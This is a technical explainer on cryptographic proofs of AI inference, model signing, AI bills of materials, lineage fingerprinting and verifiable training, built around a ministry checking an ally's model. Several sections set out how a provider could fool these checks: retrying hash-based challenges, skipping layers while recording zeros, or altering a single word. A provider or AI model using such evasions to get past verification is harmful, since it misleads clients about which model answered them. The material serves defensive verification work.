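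Softmax is the most important of these steps. It turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In Solberg's system, the provider finds the largest score and subtracts each score from it. It looks up the exponentials in a fixed table of whole numbers, adds them up, and uses another table for the division. If the provider named too small a score as the largest, some difference would be negative, and the lookup would fail because the exponential table has no rows for negative differences.

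The provider also has to prove that every pair of numbers it used is really in the table. A random challenge first combines each input and output into a single number. Suppose the table then contains 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the provider looked up 4, 9 and 4. It states how often it used each entry, and the client checks this equation at a random value of Z:

1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) + 1/(Z − 4) = 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9)

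The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry used. If the provider had looked up 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), which nothing on the right could match, so the two sides would differ for almost every Z.

This method, called LogUp, can miss a false value that is looked up too many times. Modulo 97, for example, a provider could look up the false value 5 exactly 97 times, and the fractions would add up to 97/(Z − 5), which is zero. Solberg's prime is about two billion, but processing 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups, so the system divides them into batches smaller than the prime.

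Rounding can go wrong in a similar way. To divide 5 by 16, an honest provider gives a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 5. Modulo 97, a quotient of 6 and a remainder of 6 also satisfy the equation, because 6 × 16 + 6 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. Solberg limits the size of every number, so any equation that holds modulo the prime also holds for ordinary whole numbers.

The proof works through the layers from the output back to the input. The client knows the prompt and the reply but none of the numbers in between. At temperature zero, the provider starts by proving that each token in the reply had the highest score, or tied for it. This reduces to a claim about the final scores at one random point. Sumcheck turns that claim into two others, one about the last layer's weights and one about that layer's input. The provider settles the claim about the weights by opening the commitment. The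 last layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the same procedure applies there. When the proof reaches the start of the model, the remaining claim is about the table that turns tokens into numbers, and the client knows which tokens went in.

The provider has to do this only once, rather than for each token it generated, because one pass covers the whole finished reply, as in a rerun.

### Replacing the client's challenges with a hash

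So far, the client has had to answer every message with a random number, called a challenge. With the Fiat–Shamir method, the provider instead computes each challenge itself by hashing the statement and everything it has sent up to that point. It cannot choose a convenient challenge, because any change to a message changes the hash unpredictably. The provider can then send the whole exchange as one file, and the client recomputes the hashes to check it.

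The provider can now try slightly different false messages in private, though, until one gets a lucky challenge. With only 97 possible challenges, this would take at most about a hundred attempts on average. Real systems therefore need a much smaller chance of error per attempt, and Solberg reports 2⁻¹⁰³. At that rate, a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts (about 18 billion billion) would still have no more than about one chance in 550 billion of succeeding.

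### How the weights stay hidden

A short proof that omits the weights can still leak them. The polynomials in a sumcheck depend on the weights, and every opened position of the stretched columns gives the client an equation involving the weights. Solberg's system has no protection against this and is meant for models with public weights. Solberg calculates that if a provider used the system for a secret model, clients could recover every weight from about 19,000 proofs.

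The usual remedy is to add random numbers that cancel out in the check. Suppose the provider wants to hide p(s) = 11 + 3s − 2s² from the example. Before the sumcheck, it commits to a random polynomial, such as m(s) = 40 + 6s + 70s², and states that m(0) + m(1) = 59. The client picks a random multiplier, say 2, and the provider sends

p(s) + 2m(s) = 91 + 15s + 41s²

The client checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 23 + 2 × 59, which is 44 modulo 97. They do, but the client cannot work out p(s) because it doesn't know m(s). The multiplier stops the provider from using the random polynomial to hide a false total. The provider also adds random entries to its tables before it commits to them, so the values it opens later look random.

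Cryptographers check that a proof hides the weights by showing that someone without them could choose the challenges first, make up messages to fit, and end up with a fake record that looks just like a real proof. If that is possible, a real proof cannot contain any information about the weights. Nobody can use this trick to cheat, because in a real proof the challenges are computed by hashing the messages, so the messages have to come first.

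Each proof opens more positions of the same stretched weights, so after enough proofs the random padding no longer hides the weights. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, hides the weights, but one commitment covers only about 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Song avoids this limit by putting the opened positions inside the zero-knowledge proof, so clients never see them.

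All these guarantees are theorems about a protocol, but the client relies on a program meant to implement it. FlashProve's developers proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also supply two programs for checking a proof, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean, which agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic still does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. A reviewer has to compare them by hand.

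### The model in the proof and the model on the server

Zero-knowledge proofs of inference use whole numbers modulo a prime, while servers run models with floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies with the hardware and the workload. The usual solution is to build a whole-number version of the model. Whole-number sums are the same in any order, so this version has exactly one correct output for each input and seed.

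Solberg's version stores each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127 and replaces every non-linear step with a table, so it closely approximates the original model but does not match it exactly. For the open model Qwen2.5-32B, this version and the 16-bit model had the same most probable token at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number model differed from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Many long replies will therefore differ from the original model's, although Solberg's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

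The proof does not cover the original model. If the evaluators tested the 16-bit version, but the ally serves the whole-number version and proves its outputs, the ministry has evidence about two different models. Solberg says the provider should serve the whole-number model itself. The evaluators would then have to test that version too.

A provider may keep its fast floating-point service and prove a whole-number copy afterwards. Song objects that the two will sometimes disagree, especially in long replies, and that an honest provider then has no valid proof to send. This breaks completeness, and it also leaks information, because whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden numbers. Even if only one reply in a million failed this way, a client that sent about a million requests could learn something from the failures. Serving the whole-number model itself still leaves some refusals,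 because Solberg's version is undefined when certain intermediate numbers grow too large, and the provider then has to give up. The ministry could not confirm such a case for a secret model, although anyone can do so for an open model by running it.

### Proving samples of the native computation

FlashProve-Next, which Song developed independently of Anthropic, leaves the floating-point service as it is and allows for its rounding. The method combines zero-knowledge proofs with spot checks:

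1. The provider commits to the weights in the format it actually uses, the hidden prompt, the sampling rule, and a limit on the rounding error of each type of operation. For example, storing a number in the common 16-bit format bfloat16 may change it by at most one part in 256.
2. It answers the request as usual and records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step.
3. It commits to this record and to the finished reply.
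4. A hash of these commitments selects random blocks of computation, with expensive blocks more likely to come up, and random tokens of the reply.
5. For each selected block, the provider proves in zero knowledge that the recorded output follows from the recorded inputs and the committed weights, to within the stated error.

Rounding errors do not build up from layer to layer, because each check starts from the inputs the server actually used. Song checked 392,928 blocks from two small models run honestly, and none exceeded its limit. To get this result, Song had to change the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. With the defaults, which allow less precise addition, 2,268 of 3,024 checks on two types of operation in one model failed, some by a factor of 31. A provider's stated limits therefore have to match its software, or its proofs of honest runs will fail.

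The tolerance was still narrow enough to detect quantization. When Song simulated an 8-bit version of one of the models, every quantized matrix product fell outside the limits.

The statement being proved is weaker than in a full proof. It limits both the share of bad computation and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule to 50% by default. A provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Song chose this limit because the common ways of saving money, such as using a smaller model or quantizing all the weights, affect nearly all of the computation.

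If at least half of the computation is bad, the chance that k random samples all miss it is at most 0.5ᵏ. Song takes 105 samples from each of three pools (computation on the prompt, computation on the reply, and the choice of tokens). A single check would need far fewer, but the provider can change a random number in its commitment to get a new selection, and repeat this until the samples miss the bad computation. With 105 samples, the chance of this succeeding within 2⁶⁴ attempts is at most 2⁻⁴¹. Getting the same protection when only 10% of the computation is bad takes 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

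Local checks also create loopholes that a full proof lacks. Any matrix multiplied by zeros gives zeros, so a provider could skip every other layer and record zeros for its inputs and outputs. In Song's test this saved 38% of the computation, and simple accounting classed only about 0.01% as bad. Song now counts a block as bad if anything it depends on, up to three steps back, is bad. A more elaborate version, which zeroes the earlier part of the text from some layer upwards, could still save most of the work on a long prompt. Song excludes it from the guarantee as too exotic, and nobody has measured how much it would harm the replies.

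The ministry has a more immediate problem, because its decision may depend on one word. Suppose the ally's reply has 150 tokens and somebody replaces "high" with "medium", then lets the model continue as normal. Only one token breaks the sampling rule, which is far below the limit. A selection of 105 tokens would include that token about half the time, but the ally could retry until the selection missed it. Song also offers a mode in which the client supplies the randomness after the provider has committed. This prevents retries, but it checks only 51 tokens and would find the altered word about 29% of the time. For a decision like this, the ministry should ask the ally to provide a proof that covers every token and to serve the whole-number model that such a proof requires.

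## What current proofs of inference cost and cover

In 2024, proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) took more than 13 minutes. By November 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve could produce a proof for a model with 400 billion parameters in about a minute. A proof's usefulness to a client depends on what it covers, which varies a great deal between systems.

### From single passes to whole replies

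In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens through Llama-2-13B. A year later, zkGPT proved one pass in 21.8 seconds on a server processor, but for GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. Newer systems prove a whole generated sequence at once, so the provider does not have to prove the growing text again for every new token (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

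DeepProve, one of these newer systems (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, CCS 2026 security conference), proves that the finished reply is correct, which takes less work than encoding the whole process of generating it. It handled 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small version of Google's Gemma 3, and verification took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. With the work split among several machines, it reached 1,855 tokens per minute.

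FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, both from November 2026, work on models of the size that companies deploy.

| System | Model and parameters | Hardware | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | one A100 GPU | one pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | server processor | one pass, probably over 32 tokens | 21.8 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | server processor | every token of a reply | 0.7 s per token |
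| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | every token of a reply, with 4,096 tokens of prompt and reply in all | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | one H100 GPU | by default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token text | 59 s |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the systems differ in hardware, security level, number format and input length. Solberg divides proving time by the number of tokens and parameters to make a rough comparison. On this measure, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, partly because its GPU is much more powerful. Sable also does less, since its proofs do not hide the weights.

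The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100, which is faster than any rate in the table. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable calls these alpha results and limits the text to about 16,000 tokens for now.

### Where the time goes

Proofs are slow partly because they cannot make good use of AI hardware. Xia and colleagues explain that GPUs have special circuits, called tensor cores, for the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use. Proofs instead need exact arithmetic modulo a prime, which runs almost entirely on the GPU's ordinary integer circuits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the computation. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens involves about 108 billion table lookups.

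FlashProve saves work because Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Pogorelec reports that the prover uses only those parameters and loads them one layer at a time. The prover therefore fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU, with about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model. The client downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once and then about 19 megabytes for each proof, which takes 21 seconds to check on one processor thread. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that only one earlier system had proved any of Maverick's output, and it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

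Anthropic's headline speed of 110 tokens per second applies only when the provider proves 24 requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 17 tokens per second for a single request. A batch of 24 takes almost four minutes, so a provider has to choose between using less compute per proof and returning proofs quickly. Sable is also faster per request in batches, because the requests share the work on the weights. It proves four 4,096-token texts in 2.7 times the time it needs for one. However, anyone who checks a Sable batch has to see all the prompts in it, so a provider can't combine requests from different clients.

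Proofs for long texts cost more per token once attention makes up much of the computation. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to all earlier ones. At a public rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, a Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384.

### The serving cost used for comparison

Anthropic says FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. The baseline was vLLM running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. Per GPU, the proofs took 72 times as long across all runs and 94 times as long when vLLM was under its heaviest load.

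Song describes this baseline as prefill time, the time a server needs to read a given text. The figures imply that each GPU read roughly 8,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Models generate text much more slowly than they read it. The proofs would therefore take less time relative to inference for a provider whose servers spend most of their time generating, provided one proof could cover the whole reply.

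In Solberg's measurements, how slow a proof looks depends heavily on the baseline. The 92.5-second proof took 50 times as long as the same work in Solberg's own serving program, but about 90 times as long as in SGLang, a widely used program, running an 8-bit version of the model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the proof took only 17 times as long as the same work in Solberg's program, mainly because the program generated that model's text very slowly. Compared with reading text alone, without generating any, the proof took 41 times as long.

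None of these ratios includes any speed lost by switching to a whole-number model, which the provider has to use for every request, including those it never proves. With 32 requests at once, Solberg's program produced 213 tokens per second, counting the time to read the prompts, while SGLang produced 366 with the 8-bit model. Much of this 42% loss comes from slow prompt reading, which better software could probably speed up. With one request at a time, the whole-number model generated text slightly faster than the 8-bit one.

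If the weights are public, a client can get strong evidence without the server doing any proving work. *Maverick* (2026), which shares its name with Meta's model, has the server compute the matrix products and the client check them with small precomputed combinations of the weights. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes, the client stores 3.3 gigabytes. The method does not suit the ally's secret model, because someone has to compute those combinations from the weights and the client also needs the table that turns tokens into numbers.

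### What the proofs leave out

By default, a FlashProve proof shows that one token is the most probable continuation of a 1,024-token text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that it doesn't check random sampling. It also accepts a reply that the provider has cut short.

Sable covers every token, the random draws and the stopping rule, but it is suitable only when the model is open and the client may see the whole input, including any hidden prompt.

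Song's FlashProve-Next covers hidden prompts and hidden reasoning without revealing them, but checks only a random sample of the computation. Its first version does not cover sampling settings chosen by the user, the log-probabilities that some APIs return, or any text from other models, such as a filter or a model that summarizes the main model's reasoning.

The ministry could work within FlashProve's limits if the ally adapted FlashProve to its own model. The decision about the port depends on one word, the rating. A default proof would cover that word if the model gave it first, at temperature zero, and the incident report and instructions fit into 1,024 tokens (about 750 words). The proof would not cover the paragraph of reasons. It also would not cover a rating that the model gave after writing out a long chain of reasoning, because the text before the rating would be too long.

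### Proofs for agents that use tools

An AI agent alternates between generating text and calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. If the provider also runs the tools, it can invent a search result and feed it to the right model, which then produces a wrong answer even though the inference ran correctly.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to the tools a model uses. If the tool is a program, a second proof shows that this program produced the result. If the tool fetches data from a website, the second proof shows that the data came from that site over an encrypted connection. The system links these proofs to the model's computation, so the client receives a single proof for the whole transcript.

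The proof needs only one pass through the model, even for a transcript with many steps, because a transformer's computation for one token never depends on later tokens. With GPT-2 and a 512-token transcript, proving took 0.40 seconds per token. The client checked the proof in 0.42 seconds, compared with 4,361 seconds for zkGPT. Proving a real run of a coding assistant took about 100 seconds.

Such a proof shows where a tool's output came from, but the output may still be false. If the ally's model looks up recent intrusions in a database, the ministry could confirm that the database returned those records, but it would still have to trust whoever entered them.

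### Proving only some of the replies

A provider with millions of requests cannot afford to prove them all at 100 times the serving cost, but it can prove a random 1%. Suppose 1,000 replies cost 1,000 units to serve. Ten proofs at 100 units each cost another 1,000, so the total doubles. In general, if the provider proves a fraction q of its replies and a proof costs h times as much as serving, the total cost is

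1 + qh

times the normal cost. Proving one reply in 1,000 adds only 10%.

As with any spot check, the chance of catching a cheating provider depends on the number of proofs. If the provider cheats on 1% of 100,000 replies and has to prove 1,000 of them, its chance of escaping detection is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. With 100 proofs, the chance is 37%. A contract can also set penalties that make cheating unprofitable. If each reply has a 1% chance of selection, the penalty for a failed proof has to be more than 100 times what the provider saves by cheating on one reply.

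This works only if the provider signs its replies before it learns which ones it must prove. The contract also has to treat a missing proof as a failed one, or a provider that had cheated would refuse to supply it. That rule could be unfair to an honest provider whose whole-number model runs into an undefined case, but these cases seem to be very rare. Solberg tested three models on about 3.45 million tokens of real text and 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, and found no undefined results. Someone who knew the weights might still be able to find an input that produces one.

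The ministry does not need to limit proofs to a sample of ratings. If it receives three ratings a day, proving all of them at Sable's price would cost about 20 cents a day. Proving ratings from a leading model would cost more, as would hiding the weights, but the expense would still be trivial compared with the cost of closing a port.

### Proving only part of each reply

FlashProve-Next applies its spot checks inside each reply, and the cost depends on σ, the limit on the share of bad computation. To keep Song's level of protection against 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider needs about

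k = 105 / log₂(1/(1 − σ))

samples from each of the three pools. This gives 105 for Song's default limit of 50%. A limit of 30% takes 205 samples and roughly doubles the proving work, and a limit of 20% takes 327 samples and roughly triples it.

Song's improved sampling prototype is still slower than a full proof. It needed 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof with 51 samples per pool, using Qwen3-0.6B. Sable proved every step of a model about 50 times as large in 92.5 seconds, although without hiding the weights. Song has not yet proved that the improved prototype hides them either. The prototype does let the provider keep its normal serving software, and the client can check the 8-megabyte proof in about 10 milliseconds. Song mentions an earlier sampled method, SLP, that does reduce the computation needed, but it still requires a whole-number model and its prototype does not hide the weights.

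Because FlashProve-Next tolerates rounding errors, a provider can also skip some of the computation on long texts. Attention gives most earlier tokens very little weight, and leaving those tokens out changes the result by no more than rounding does. Song tested this on Qwen3-4B, assuming the provider knew in advance which tokens it could skip. On texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, it could skip 34% to 55% of the computation. Recording one more value from each attention step reduced this to between 19% and 37%. A real provider would save less. The client would probably notice little difference in the replies, but would be paying for computation the provider had skipped.

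### Errors in the proof software

A small mistake in the software can make a proof worthless. For one of Solberg's tests, a forger altered an intermediate step in a small model so that every token of the reply changed. The checking program rejected the forgery but would have accepted it if one of the equations it checks had taken a different form. Solberg's tests also corrupt every message of a proof in turn and confirm that the program rejects each corrupted version, but such tests can find only the mistakes that somebody thought to look for.

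A machine-checked theorem covers every possible forgery, including those nobody has imagined. This was especially useful for FlashProve because, as Constantin reports, Claude helped build it and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The slower of its two checkers, the one in Lean, provably accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. For a decision as important as closing a port, the ministry could wait for the slower checker instead of relying on the faster one.

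A soundness theorem doesn't show that the statement being proved is the one the client needs. A system that ignores random sampling can have a correct soundness theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover sampling. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with what the provider promised.

FlashProve's prover, the program that creates the proofs, has not been formally verified. This is mainly a risk for the provider. A faulty prover cannot make a sound checking program accept a false statement, but a prover that generated its random masks badly could leak the weights while producing proofs that all pass. The ally would therefore want its own engineers to audit the prover before using it with a secret model.

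### The size and ability of the committed model

Even with perfect software, a proof of inference does not show how capable the committed model is. A provider could advertise a model with 400 billion parameters and commit to a file of that size in which most of the parameters contribute nothing useful. The client would receive valid proofs from a model that performs like a much smaller one, because the proofs confirm only that the provider carried out each operation correctly, whether or not it affected the reply.

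The provider could also profit from this, because it can skip the useless operations on ordinary requests without changing the replies. It would have to include them only when it made a proof, so if it proved 1% of replies, it would still keep most of the saving.

With an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights and study the model directly. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by hiding the weights. FlashProve-Next is designed to hide even the number of layers and their width, though its current version still reveals the rough shape of some models. Clients also see upper limits on model size, but these don't rule out a model smaller than advertised.

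The number of parameters is a poor guide to quality, since even a legitimate mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its weights for each token. The ministry should care more about how well the ally's model predicts attacks. It could send the model old incident reports whose outcomes the ally does not know, and ask for a proof with each rating. The proofs would show that the committed model produced the ratings being scored.

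## Signatures, lineage tests and proofs of training

The ministry can measure how well the committed model predicts by scoring it on old incident reports, but the scores don't show who trained it, which earlier model it was built on or what data it learned from. A signed record is the weakest evidence of this history because it relies on somebody writing it truthfully. Tests that compare two models don't rely on the developer's word, and evidence from the training run can show how the weights were produced.

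### Signed model files

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing models maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. A program hashes every file in the model, including the weights, settings and tokenizer, then lists the hashes in one document and signs it. Anyone can later hash the files again and check the signature. The publisher can sign with its own key or use Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to an online identity, so the publisher has no long-term key to guard.

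OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), an interview with Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, describes how several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face have published models under the name Llama. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that the name doesn't prove who made a model. A signature lets users tell Meta's files from the rest. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and Maruseac says that Kaggle, another model-sharing site, now creates signatures during upload.

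Maruseac also mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by tampering with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a half-trained model. Training then resumed from the damaged copy. If a company signed the finished model without noticing the tampering, the signature would still be valid, and a customer could not find the damage by reading the weights. According to Maruseac, users only discover that a model is malicious when they run it.

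The ministry would need an inspector or attested serving software to check a signature on the ally's files, just as it would with a bare hash. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif points out that Sigstore signs stored model files but doesn't cover the model's outputs or the origin of its training data.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that users can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of such a list for AI systems. Its seven groups of entries cover the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. They supplement the standard software entries, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated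 in July.

Several entries would have helped in the cases described at the start. The model description includes the model's lineage, such as an earlier model that the developer fine-tuned (trained further on new examples) or distilled (used as a teacher for the new model). A complete list for Composer 2 would have named Kimi K2.5. The data flow entry includes the outside APIs that a system calls, so a developer that passed users' prompts to a competitor's model would have to disclose this or omit it from the list. For datasets, Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems* reports that the list covers origin, content, statistical properties, licences and the tools that made or changed the data.

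The G7 list is voluntary, and its author signs it. The signature shows who wrote the list and that nobody has changed it since. The author need not be the company that made the model, and may know only what that company disclosed. Sharif notes that the two common formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. If the contractor falsely tells the ally that it trained the model from scratch, the ally can in good faith sign a list that repeats the claim.

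In March 2026 Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) revised its guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The guidance tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials from suppliers, keep a register of the exact model versions they have tested and approved, and consider audit rights in contracts. It also recommends file formats that hold only weights, because some model files can contain code that runs when a user opens them. It warns that hashes and signatures verify data only against the source and do not cover changes made before publication.

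This advice is most useful to an organisation that receives a model or can negotiate with its supplier. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations with their own list of security goals and found that none covers service integrity from the customer's side. A ministry could therefore follow all of them and still not know which model answered its queries.

OpenSSF plans to let the signature file carry more specific statements, for example that a model reached a certain score on a dataset, or that model B is a quantized copy of model A. At present each statement needs its own file, so a model with a long history could need dozens. One proposal puts each statement on its own line in a single file, but somebody could then delete an unwelcome line without affecting the others. The working group had not settled the format by July 2026. Even with a sound format, a signed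 test score would be only as reliable as the organisation that ran the test.

### Receipts that pass through resellers

Signed files and lists describe a model before anyone uses it, whereas AEX, the signed receipt that Guan proposes, describes a single exchange. Its basic form ties one request to one reply, but intermediaries often change requests along the way for good reasons.

Suppose the ministry reaches the ally's model through a contractor's gateway, which removes officers' names from the incident reports. The gateway hashes each report before and after the change and signs the pair of hashes, as does any other intermediary that rewrites the request. Each "before" hash must match the request as the previous party sent it, and the final "after" hash must match the request the server received. Intermediaries sign similar receipts for changes to the reply. The ministry can then see who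 made each change and treat any difference not covered by a receipt as tampering.

A client can also make a receipt cover fields that its request did *not* contain. If the ministry set no limit on reply length and a reseller added one to save money, the hashes would no longer match.

Many services send a reply in pieces as the model generates it. AEX links the pieces in the same way as a measured boot links pieces of software:

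cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the hash of piece number i. The starting value c₀ depends on the request. With a signature on the final value, the client can tell whether an intermediary dropped, altered or reordered any piece.

The ministry doesn't see the text between two intermediaries, so it cannot judge whether a signed change was reasonable. The gateway might remove the name of the port along with the officers' names and sign a correct receipt for the change. The ministry also has to decide beforehand whose signatures it accepts. The receipts do help it establish afterwards who was responsible for a bad rating.

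### Comparing the weights of two models

A developer that fine-tunes another company's model leaves traces in the weights, even if it denies having used the model. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so the new weights stay close to the originals. Two models trained separately from different random starting weights don't resemble each other in this way.

A developer can try to hide the resemblance by shuffling the units inside a layer. The units have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the model computes. A number-by-number comparison of the files would then fail. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier methods, including HuRef, which instead derives its fingerprint from invariant parameters, and REEF, which compares the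 internal representations that two models form.

An auditor with access to the ally's weights could compare them with those of every open model from a barred supplier. Comparing the models part by part might reveal a single borrowed component, like the Qwen vision encoder in Naver Cloud's entry.

### Testing descent through an API

Wu and colleagues' own method, TCF, needs only text replies from the suspect model. The fingerprints of live services described earlier help a client decide whether an endpoint runs a particular model. TCF also aims to recognise models that somebody has made from it. Whoever runs the test needs the weights of the supposed ancestor, the source model:

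1. The tester gives the source model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B.
2. The tester picks an answer that the source model considers very unlikely, say D.
3. A search program uses the source model's weights to find a string of tokens that makes the model answer D when the string stands in front of the question.
4. The tester keeps the prompt if the source model now answers D reliably.
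5. After collecting 20 such prompts, the tester sends them to the suspect model and counts how often it gives the planned answer.

The test statistic is the target accuracy,

TA = (number of planned answers) / 20

and the tester declares the suspect a descendant if TA reaches a threshold set in advance. Unrelated models may well agree on the right answer to a question, so agreement of that kind proves little. They have much less reason to share the same wrong answer after the same odd string, because the search fitted the string to the details of one model's weights.

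Further training changes those details and weakens the effect. Wu and colleagues measure this with log-odds,

L = ln(q / (1 − q))

where q is the probability of the planned answer. Suppose a string raises the source model's q to 98.2%, so that L = 4. If fine-tuning lowers L by an amount d, the descendant gives the planned answer with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(4−d))

Wu and colleagues found that d was at most about 2.97 for 90% of the combinations of descendant and prompt. The next table shows how this affects a test with a threshold of 12 planned answers out of 20, assuming every prompt has the same d and the answers are independent.

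| Loss of log-odds, d | Probability of the planned answer | Chance of missing the descendant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | almost 0 |
| 2.9 | 75% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |

An unrelated model that picks among the four answers at random reaches 12 planned answers only about once in 1,100 tests. However, some strings also push unrelated models towards the planned answer, and an unrelated model that gave it half the time would reach 12 in 25% of tests. Stronger strings don't fix this, because the strongest ones were also more likely to influence unrelated models. Wu and colleagues therefore stop searching as soon as a string is strong enough.

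The tests of TCF covered four source models with up to eight billion weights. For each source model, they included 9 to 16 descendants, such as fine-tuned and pruned versions (pruning removes some of the weights), and 8 to 11 unrelated models. On average, a randomly chosen descendant scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model 98.6% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the best earlier method. For three of the four source models, every descendant scored higher than every unrelated model. These are small samples for a test that may support an accusation of theft. Even if none of nine unrelated models is wrongly identified as a descendant, the true rate of false accusations could plausibly be as high as 28%.

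Distillation is harder to detect. The developer trains a new model on the source model's answers, so the two may never have shared any weights. Comparing their weights then reveals nothing, and there is no particular reason to expect a string fitted to the source model's weights to work on the new model. Wu and colleagues do not list distilled models among the descendants that TCF is meant to detect.

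The ministry could use TCF on the ally's model without the ally's weights, because the weights of many possible ancestors are public. If the ministry bars a supplier, it can build 20 prompts from each of that supplier's open models and mix them with its ordinary requests. A high score would justify questioning the ally closely, but a low score would be weaker evidence, since heavy further training can erase the effect and a provider might filter out prompts that begin with strange strings. The ministry should keep its prompts secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to answer them differently.

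### Retraining to check a training run

A lineage test may show that the ally's model descends from a known one, but not what the contractor did to it afterwards. Someone has to check the training itself to find that out.

Jia and colleagues published an early proposal, proof-of-learning, in 2021. The developer saves checkpoints during training, and a trusted party later checks them against the claimed training sequence. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, NeurIPS 2024) recounts how several teams forged proofs of training that had not taken place as claimed. The checker has to tolerate small differences in the weights, because rounding changes them slightly even in an honest rerun, and the teams exploited this tolerance. Choi and colleagues later found a check that resists several of the known attacks, but it relies on the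 model temporarily overfitting the data it has just seen, which may not always happen.

Srivastava and colleagues allow no tolerance for differences between the trainer's results and the auditor's. When they trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on three types of NVIDIA chip with the same software and random seed, its accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%. To get identical results, the trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than they need and round after each operation. This removes most differences, but the two can still round differently when the exact value is close to the point where rounding switches from down to up.

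Suppose the trainer and the auditor both round to one decimal place. The trainer's chip gives 0.3499, which rounds to 0.3, and the auditor's gives 0.3501, which rounds to 0.4. The trainer logs "down", so the auditor also rounds down and gets 0.3. But copying every rounding direction would create new mismatches. If the trainer had 0.3001 and the auditor 0.2999, rounding down would give the auditor 0.2 instead of 0.3. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values far enough from the nearest tenth, and both parties round the rest to the nearest tenth.

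The check is "optimistic" because nobody retrains anything unless the client has doubts:

1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, hashes them and combines the hashes into one value.
2. If the client becomes suspicious, an auditor gets the data, the random seed and the rounding log, and repeats the training.
3. If the auditor's combined hash differs from the trainer's, the two find the first checkpoint at which they disagree, using the binary search described earlier.
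4. A judge repeats only the stretch of training just before that checkpoint and decides who is wrong.

A trainer that refuses to reveal one of its hashes fails the audit. With this method, the team reproduced the training of ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, with 117 million, exactly on all three chips. Proof-of-learning would have needed more than 140 times as much storage to reach a low error rate, which would still not have been zero. (Verde needs no rounding log, because its library fixes the order of addition.)

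The auditor still has to pay for a second training run and see the data. To show the auditor that data, the ally would have to hand over the intelligence it trained the model on.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

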